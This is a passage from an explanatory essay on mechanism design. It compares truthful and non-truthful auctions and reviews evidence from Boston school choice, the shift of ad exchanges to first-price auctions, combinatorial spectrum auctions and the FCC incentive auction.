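A distribution is regular if a seller's marginal revenue never rises as the seller lowers the price to reach more buyers. Regular distributions form a wider class than the first and include those in which a few buyers have very high values. For the first class, the sample-bid mechanism always earns at least 77 per cent of the best possible revenue, while no truthful mechanism can guarantee more than 65 per cent. For regular distributions, the figures are 54 and 51 per cent.

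No mechanism, truthful or not, can guarantee a ratio below 1.073, because when all buyers have the same value, a buyer knows the sample exactly and can imitate buyers from other distributions. The revelation gap is therefore between 1.19 and 1.47 for monotone hazard rates, and between 1.07 and 1.86 for regular distributions.

### Computing where the data is

Feng and colleagues contrast the revelation principle with a principle from systems design, that computation should happen where the data is. This is their reading of the end-to-end argument, which Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark made in 1984. When the buyer knows the distribution and the seller doesn't, the argument favours letting the buyer do any calculation that depends on it.

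The seller could also ask the buyer to report the distribution along with her value, and compute her best bid for her. She would have no reason to lie, so this is a truthful mechanism in a wider sense. The revelation gap exists because Feng and colleagues count a mechanism as truthful only if it asks for the value alone. But a whole distribution is a lot to report. If several agents know the distribution, the seller can also ask them about each other. Mechanisms that do this can come arbitrarily close to the best possible revenue, but Feng and colleagues call them "arguably impractical".

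A non-truthful mechanism doesn't necessarily need less information. Hartline and Taggart show how to reverse the revelation principle and turn an optimal truthful mechanism into one where winners pay their bids. The resulting mechanism, which they describe as a theoretical novelty, is complicated and depends on the details of the distribution. The informational loss also shrinks as data accumulates, and with enough samples from a regular distribution, a seller using a truthful mechanism can get arbitrarily close to the optimal revenue.

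### What the buyer has to know

For a distribution with a monotone hazard rate, the buyer in the sample-bid mechanism only has to know the average value. For other distributions, she may need to know much more, because the formula for her best bid depends on the distribution. Suppose the chance that a value exceeds *x* is 1/(1 + *x*), and *α* is 1/2. If her value is *v*, her best bid is then 2*v* − 1, or 0 if this is negative. With a value of 3 she should bid 5, which is more than her value, and with a value of 0.8 she should bid 0.6, which is less.

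The buyer also risks a loss. In the uniform example, a buyer with a value of 0.6 should bid 1, but if the sample is 0.9, she pays 0.9. With a posted price, she would never pay more than her value.

The seller's advantage depends on the buyer's judgement. If buyers in the uniform example think the average value is 0.7 instead of 0.5, only those with values above 0.7 take part, and the seller earns 0.15, less than the 0.1875 from the best truthful price based on the sample. If they think the average is 0.3, the seller earns 0.35, more than any mechanism could earn from buyers who know the distribution. Buyers with values between 0.3 and 0.5 then lose money on average.

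## What has happened where participants had to do the strategic work?

Schools, advertising exchanges and governments have run mechanisms that, like the sample-bid mechanism, rely on participants' judgement. Their records show how well parents and firms coped.

### School places in Boston

Until 2005, Boston asked families to rank up to five public schools. The city began with first choices. If a school had more first-choice applicants than seats, it took them in order of priority, which depended mainly on whether a child had a sibling there or lived within walking distance. A lottery broke ties. These assignments were final. The city then offered any remaining seats to children who had ranked the school second, and so on down the lists.

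Priority therefore helped a child only against others who had ranked the school equally high. Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each, and Sam, Sofia and Tom all like A best, then B, then C. Tom has the highest priority at A, and Sam has priority at B because he lives next to it. If all three are honest, Tom gets A, Sam gets B in the second round and Sofia gets C. But if Sofia sees that she has no chance at A, she can rank B first and get it before anyone looks at Sam's second choice. Sam then ends up at C, and could have got B only by falsely ranking it first himself.

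Deferred acceptance prevents this because schools accept students only provisionally. In the version where students apply to schools, Sofia may hold the seat at B for a while, but Sam applies there once A rejects him and takes the seat because he has higher priority. Honest ranking is a dominant strategy for students in this version.

Pathak and Sönmez, in *Leveling the Playing Field*, generalise the example by assuming that some students are sincere and always rank schools honestly, while others are sophisticated and play a best response. The equilibrium outcomes under Boston's rule are the stable matchings of a modified market, in which sincere students lose priority to sophisticated ones at every school except their first choice. In the best of these equilibria, every sophisticated student does at least as well as under deferred acceptance.

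Boston's officials wanted evidence that parents behaved this way. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) describes the researchers' search for it after the school department invited them to a meeting in October 2003. They had the lists that families submitted but couldn't know what the families truly preferred, so they looked for a choice that would be a mistake whatever a family's preferences. A school is overdemanded if more children rank it first than it has seats, which means it fills in the first round. A family that ranks such a school second has no chance of getting a seat there, and loses the chance to compete for its third choice in the second round.

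Some parents understood this. A parents' group in the west of the city advised its members to follow a popular first choice with a less popular "safe" second choice, and the department's own guide suggested considering less popular schools. At the Lyndon elementary school, which had 50 places, 151 children ranked it first and only 45 ranked it second. Other parents seem not to have understood. The Timilty, a citywide middle school, had 263 places. It was the first choice of 618 children, the second choice of 536 and the third choice of 388, and the last two groups had no chance of a place. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that parents interested in citywide schools lacked a neighbourhood group to advise them.

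Of the 15,135 students in the main analysis of the 2001–02 school year, 2,910 listed two overdemanded schools as their top two choices. More than a quarter of these students (782) got no place at any school on their list, compared with 5 to 8 per cent of all applicants. But only 63 of the 782 would have got a listed school if they had deleted the wasted second choice. That figure understates the harm, because families can make many other mistakes that leave no trace in the lists. It is also uncertain, because it comes from a replica of the assignment algorithm that gave about 7 per cent of students a different result from the real one. The data are therefore clear evidence that some families played badly, but they don't measure how much those families lost.

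In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to adopt deferred acceptance. The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, argued that a truthful rule "levels the playing field" for parents who don't strategise well. A task force had earlier recommended a different truthful mechanism, top trading cycles, which in effect lets students swap their priorities at different schools. Payzant objected that students shouldn't be able to trade their priority at a sibling's school.

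Later work complicates the claim that sincere families lose from a rule like Boston's. Pathak and Sönmez assume that each school has a strict priority order, but in practice many children fall into the same priority group and a lottery decides between them. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, prove that in large random markets with such coarse priorities, many sincere students prefer Boston's rule to deferred acceptance and many prefer the reverse, as do many sophisticated students. In Akbarpour, Kapor and Neilson's (2022) model, where schools have no priorities, the students who prefer a manipulable rule are those with an outside option. A family that can afford a private school can risk listing the most popular public school first, while a family without that option has to list a safer one.

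Experience may not lead families to an equilibrium either. *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2022) considers families who respond to the previous admission results. Assignments converge to the deferred acceptance outcome if families start out optimistic about their chances, but if they start out pessimistic, assignments may cycle among outcomes that are worse for some students and better for none. For example, families may avoid a school one year because it was hard to get into the year before, then all apply the next year because it had places to spare.

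### Advertising exchanges change their rules

When someone opens a web page, an exchange may auction the page's advertising space within milliseconds. Most exchanges used second-price auctions until about 2019, when several moved to first-price auctions. According to *‘It’s going to be a big change for us’*, a report in the trade publication Digiday, Google made the same change after rivals such as Index Exchange and OpenX. Google's exchange handles about half of the world market, so most advertisers had to adjust.

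*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* attributes the switch to first-price auctions partly to header bidding, which lets a website collect first-price bids from several exchanges before it holds a final auction. Websites also used these bids to set the minimum price in another exchange's second-price auction. Advertisers could not check these minimum prices and suspected manipulation. In a first-price auction, they at least know they will pay what they bid. Google presented the switch as a simplification.

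But the change also made bidding harder, because an advertiser could no longer just bid its value. Finding an equilibrium can be hard even for a bidder who knows how its rivals' values are distributed, and advertisers often don't know how many rivals they have. Most advertisers bid through intermediaries called demand-side platforms, which began to offer bid-shading software. The software uses past winning prices to predict the lowest bid likely to win, and lowers the advertiser's bid towards it.

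Digiday reports that PubMatic and The Trade Desk, which offer bid shading, say it saves advertisers 20 per cent on average. Both companies have an interest in the claim, and advertisers can't see the data behind the software's predictions. Digiday's *Bid shading is losing favor with wary advertisers* says that buyers, who took to the software when it appeared in 2017, increasingly doubt it.

### How quickly bids adjusted

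Publishers on one exchange switched to first-price auctions at different times, and *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (2021) compares the prices of those that had switched with the prices of those that hadn't. Prices jumped by 35 to 75 per cent immediately after a switch. After the later switches, they fell back to about the second-price level within about 60 days. This is consistent with bidders shading too little at first and then learning. But the data are daily averages, so we can't tell from them whether the same bidders learned or other advertisers left.

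Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, examined individual bids on another platform, which switched all at once in early 2019. At one large American website, prices and revenue rose, then returned to their earlier levels after about five weeks. They then looked at 19 million bids that four large intermediaries placed for 11 long-running advertisements, from one month before the switch to three months after it. In each case, the bidder, the advertisement, the website and the position on it stayed the same.

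On average, bids fell by only 5 per cent, and the price these bidders paid rose by about 35 per cent. Alcobendas and Zeithammer judge whether a bid was too high by working out how much the bidder would have to value the space for the bid to make sense. Suppose a bid of $1.00 wins 30 per cent of the time and a bid of $0.80 wins 24 per cent of the time. A bidder with value *x* expects 0.30(*x* − 1.00) from the higher bid and 0.24(*x* − 0.80) from the lower one, so the higher bid is better only if *x* is above $1.80. If the bidder offered $1.30 for the same space when honesty was a dominant strategy, a bid of $1.00 is now too high.

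In general, let *G*(*b*) be the probability that a bid of *b* wins. A bidder who prefers *b* to a bid lower by *s* must have a value of at least

*b* + *s* · *G*(*b* − *s*) / (*G*(*b*) − *G*(*b* − *s*)).

This method doesn't assume equilibrium, so it suits a market in transition. Alcobendas and Zeithammer estimated *G* separately for each bid, using the highest rival bids in similar auctions a few hours before or after.

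On average, the bids made sense only if the space had become about 30 per cent more valuable to the bidders after the switch, and this figure showed no downward trend over the three months. At the end of that period, bidders were still shading too little on about three quarters of the advertisements. Alcobendas and Zeithammer also used a stricter test, which took each bidder's highest weekly average bid before the switch as its true value, and still found too little shading for seven of the 11 advertisements in most weeks.

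Alcobendas and Zeithammer considered whether the bidders valued the space more, but bids didn't rise systematically during the three months. The same intermediary could do well for one client and badly for another. One cut its bids on one advertisement by 29 per cent in the first month and raised them on another by 24 per cent. This contrast suggests inattention more than a lack of skill, although they couldn't establish the cause. They also warn that 11 long-running advertisements don't represent the whole market. Prices on the website returned to normal while these bidders went on overpaying, so other advertisers must have adjusted, perhaps by bidding less or by moving to other websites.

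Learning from one's own records is also difficult. A bidder tends to bid low when its rivals do, so its records make low bids look more successful than they would be against ordinary competition. It has to experiment to find out how a lower bid would do. But this error would make bids too low, so it can't explain why the bids were too high.

### Who gained from the switch?

Websites gained for a few weeks at the expense of advertisers who had not adjusted, but it is unclear who gained in the long run. Some exchanges reported large revenue losses after switching. The *Revenue* paper points out that exchanges changed at different times and that advertising budgets move with the economy, so an exchange can't easily tell how much of a change in its income came from the auction format.

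The paper offers a theoretical reason to expect lower revenue. An advertiser typically gives an intermediary a budget and judges it by return on investment (profit divided by the amount spent), which changes the best bid. Suppose three bidders have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and two of them bid half their value. If the third has value *v* and bids *b*, it wins with probability (2*b*)², and its return when it wins is (*v* − *b*)/*b*. Its expected return is therefore 4*b*(*v* − *b*), which is largest at *b* = *v*/2. Bidding half one's value is therefore an equilibrium, and the seller earns 0.375 on average. Bidders who maximise profit would bid two thirds of their value, and the seller would earn 0.5.

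In a second-price auction, both kinds of bidder do best by bidding their true value, because the return is positive exactly when the price is below the value. The seller earns 0.5 in either case. The difference in revenue between the two auctions shrinks as the number of bidders grows. With ten bidders, the same calculation gives 0.81 for the first-price auction and 0.82 for the second-price auction.

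Low revenue might also mean that bidding programs have learned to keep prices down together. Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz found this in simulations of first-price auctions between programs that used Q-learning, though telling the programs the winning bid after each auction made them compete again. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* tests several other widely used learning methods, and their bids moved towards the equilibrium. These simulations show that low revenue isn't proof of collusion, but they assume a stable market, so they don't rule out collusion on real exchanges.

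### Missing bids in spectrum auctions

Governments sell the right to use radio frequencies, usually as many separate licences. Phone companies often want particular combinations, so at least eight countries, including the United Kingdom and Canada, have used the combinatorial clock auction. In its first phase, the centre quotes a price for every licence and each bidder names the package it wants at those prices. The centre raises the price of any licence that too many bidders want, and bidders choose again, until no such licence remains. Bidders may then submit sealed bids for as many other packages as they like. The centre chooses the best allocation from all the bids and sets payments close to those of VCG.

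The auction is fully efficient if bidders name their most profitable package in each round and then bid their true value for every package. *(Un)expected Bidder Behavior in Spectrum Auctions* (Kroemer, Bichler and Goetzendorff, 2015) explains that nobody can do this in a large sale because there are too many packages. Canada offered 98 licences in its 2014 auction, and a national bidder could choose among up to 18^14 packages, or nearly 400 quadrillion. Bidders can list only a tiny fraction of these, and the auctioneer treats every package they leave out as worth nothing to them.

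Missing bids can lower both welfare and revenue, as an example with invented numbers shows. A government sells three identical licences in a VCG auction. One, two or three licences are worth 10, 18 or 24 to Red, and 8, 14 or 18 to Blue. If both bid on every quantity, Red gets two licences and pays 10, and Blue gets one and pays 6, for a total value of 26 and revenue of 16. If Red bids only on three licences and Blue only on two, Red gets all three and pays 14, the value of Blue's only bid, and the total value falls to 24.

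Bichler, Shabalin and Wolf (2013), in *Do core-selecting Combinatorial Clock Auctions always lead to high efficiency?*, compared the combinatorial clock auction with the older simultaneous multi-round auction in the laboratory. In the older auction, bidders bid on individual licences in parallel, and prices rise until nobody wants to bid again. The experiments used two sets of values, one resembling a sale of a single frequency band and the other a sale of several bands. Subjects in the combinatorial clock auction bid on only a fraction of the packages that were worth something to them. They chose packages based on how well the licences fitted together and how profitable the packages looked after the first phase. The combinatorial clock auction was significantly less efficient than the older auction in the sale of several bands, and it raised less revenue in both sales.

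In the older auction, a bidder who needs two licences together may win only one and pay more for it than it is worth alone. The combinatorial format was meant to remove this well-known weakness. But in the older auction, the centre can add up separate bids on individual licences to get a rough value for every combination, without bidders listing them all. In the combinatorial auction, it has no such estimate for packages that bidders leave out.

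### When early bids limit later ones

Bidders can also hurt themselves in the first phase. To stop them from hiding their interest until the end, the centre uses their earlier choices to cap their sealed bids. Suppose a firm values licence A at 60 and licence B at 55. At the final clock prices of 50 for A and 40 for B, its best choice is B, for a profit of 15. If it asks for A instead, the centre infers that the firm values A at least 10 more than B. The firm can still bid 60 for A in the sealed phase, but only 50 for B, which is worth 55 to it. The centre may then give B to a company that values it less.

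Kroemer and colleagues found that laboratory bidders often failed to choose their most profitable package in the first phase, and they attribute an efficiency loss of about 5 per cent to these choices. They also analysed the published bids from the British auction of 2013 and the Canadian auction of 2014. The companies' choices in the first phase were often inconsistent with maximising profit under fixed values, and surprisingly many of their sealed bids were exactly at the cap. This suggests that the cap kept them from bidding their full value, but no one outside the companies knows those values.

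Some of the missing and odd bids were not errors, since a company may have a limited budget, revise its values when it sees what others want, or bid strategically. In some versions of the auction, a company can be sure of keeping the package it held at the end of the first phase, so it can place extra bids that it expects to lose to raise its rivals' payments. Regulators later withheld information about unsold licences to make this riskier. Missing or odd bids are therefore weaker evidence of computing difficulties in real auctions than in a laboratory. Revenue is also an uncertain guide. The British sale of 2013 raised less than expected and prompted an investigation by the National Audit Office, while the Austrian sale of the same year raised a lot.

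Rules for describing preferences more compactly can reduce the problem. For its 2015 auction, Canada planned to let bidders combine some sealed bids, so one list could cover many packages. Language-model proxies that guess the missing values have a similar purpose.

### Leaving the hard problems to the centre

In 2016 and 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ran an auction that divided the work differently. It bought broadcasting rights from television stations, moved the stations that stayed on the air into fewer channels, and sold the freed frequencies to mobile phone companies. Nearby stations interfere with each other if they use the same channel. Deciding whether a given set of stations fits into a given number of channels is an NP-complete problem, similar to colouring a map with a limited number of colours when any two regions may share a border.

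The FCC offered each station a price for going off the air and lowered it round by round. At each new price, the station could accept the offer, or leave the auction and keep broadcasting. Some stations could also choose to move to a less valuable band. Before lowering a station's price, the FCC checked whether the station would still fit into the remaining channels along with all the stations that had already left the auction. If it wouldn't, the FCC had to buy it, and its price stopped falling.

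Suppose three stations all interfere with one another and only two channels remain. Going off the air would cost P $5 million, Q $8 million and R $12 million, and the price starts at $20 million and falls. R leaves the auction at $12 million and Q leaves at $8 million, and both stay on the air. They take the two channels, so the FCC buys P for $8 million. P's owner only had to compare the current price with what the station was worth to it. For an owner with one station, this makes the auction obviously strategy-proof in Li's sense.

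The centre had to run a check each time it wanted to lower a price, tens of thousands in all. Neil Newman, Alexandre Fréchette and Kevin Leyton-Brown built the software for these checks. In tests on simulated auctions, it completed nearly all of them within about a minute. If it ran out of time, the centre assumed the station no longer fitted and stopped lowering its price. An unfinished check could therefore make the government pay too much, but it couldn't cause interference, and it gave no station a reason to lie.

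Mobile phone companies paid $19.8 billion for the frequencies of 14 channels, and 175 stations received $10.05 billion. The FCC gave up some efficiency by using a falling-price procedure, which doesn't always select the cheapest possible set of stations, in order to have a problem that it could solve in time and that owners could understand.

Owners with several stations had a harder decision. If one company owned both P and Q, it could withdraw Q at the start. R would still leave at 12, but P's price would then stop falling at 12 instead of 8, and Q would keep broadcasting as before. Ulrich Doraszelski, Katja Seim and others argued that such companies had an incentive to do this.

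### Misreporting under truthful rules

Evidence from other truthful mechanisms suggests that many people keep strategising even when they have no reason to, contrary to the assumption behind the Boston reform. Medical graduates in the United States get their hospital posts through a version of deferred acceptance in which they do the applying, so honest ranking is generally their best strategy. In 2018, Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek published an experiment with 1,714 medical students who had just taken part in the real match. The students played a similar matching game for money, and 23 per cent misreported their preferences.

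Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found the same behaviour in a real admissions system. Israeli graduate programmes in psychology let applicants separately rank a place with a scholarship and the same place without one. The scholarship came without conditions, and the programmes couldn't see the rankings, but applicants often ranked the unfunded place higher or left the funded one out. They seem to have feared that asking for money would hurt their chances. Weaker applicants made this mistake more often.

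An error rate can overstate the harm, since an applicant who had no chance of a scholarship loses nothing by leaving it out. In the Boston data, by contrast, families that wasted their second choice had sometimes given up a place they could have had. Misreporting rates alone therefore don't show which of the two kinds of rule harms participants more.

Participants may also keep using their old strategies after a mechanism changes. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues expected parents to go on following advice about the old rule for several years, so they tested what would happen if nobody changed their lists from 2001–02. They found that 73.7 per cent of children entering elementary school would get their stated first choice under deferred acceptance, compared with 77.9 per cent under the old rule. The share getting one of their top three choices would be about the same under both rules. Slow adjustment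 therefore wouldn't do much harm, but it would delay the benefit of a truthful rule. In New York, the high school match seems to have worked better in its second year of deferred acceptance than in its first.

A minor rule can also remove the incentive to be honest. Boston's old system let families list only five schools. If deferred acceptance had kept that limit, a family whose five favourites were all popular would have needed to leave one off to make room for a safer school. The proposals for Boston let families list as many schools as they wished.

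Under a truthful rule, the school department can at least advise every family to rank schools in the order they like them. Under the old rule, it advised families to consider less popular schools, which helped those who did so only because others did not. If every family had followed this advice, those schools would have filled up in the first round.
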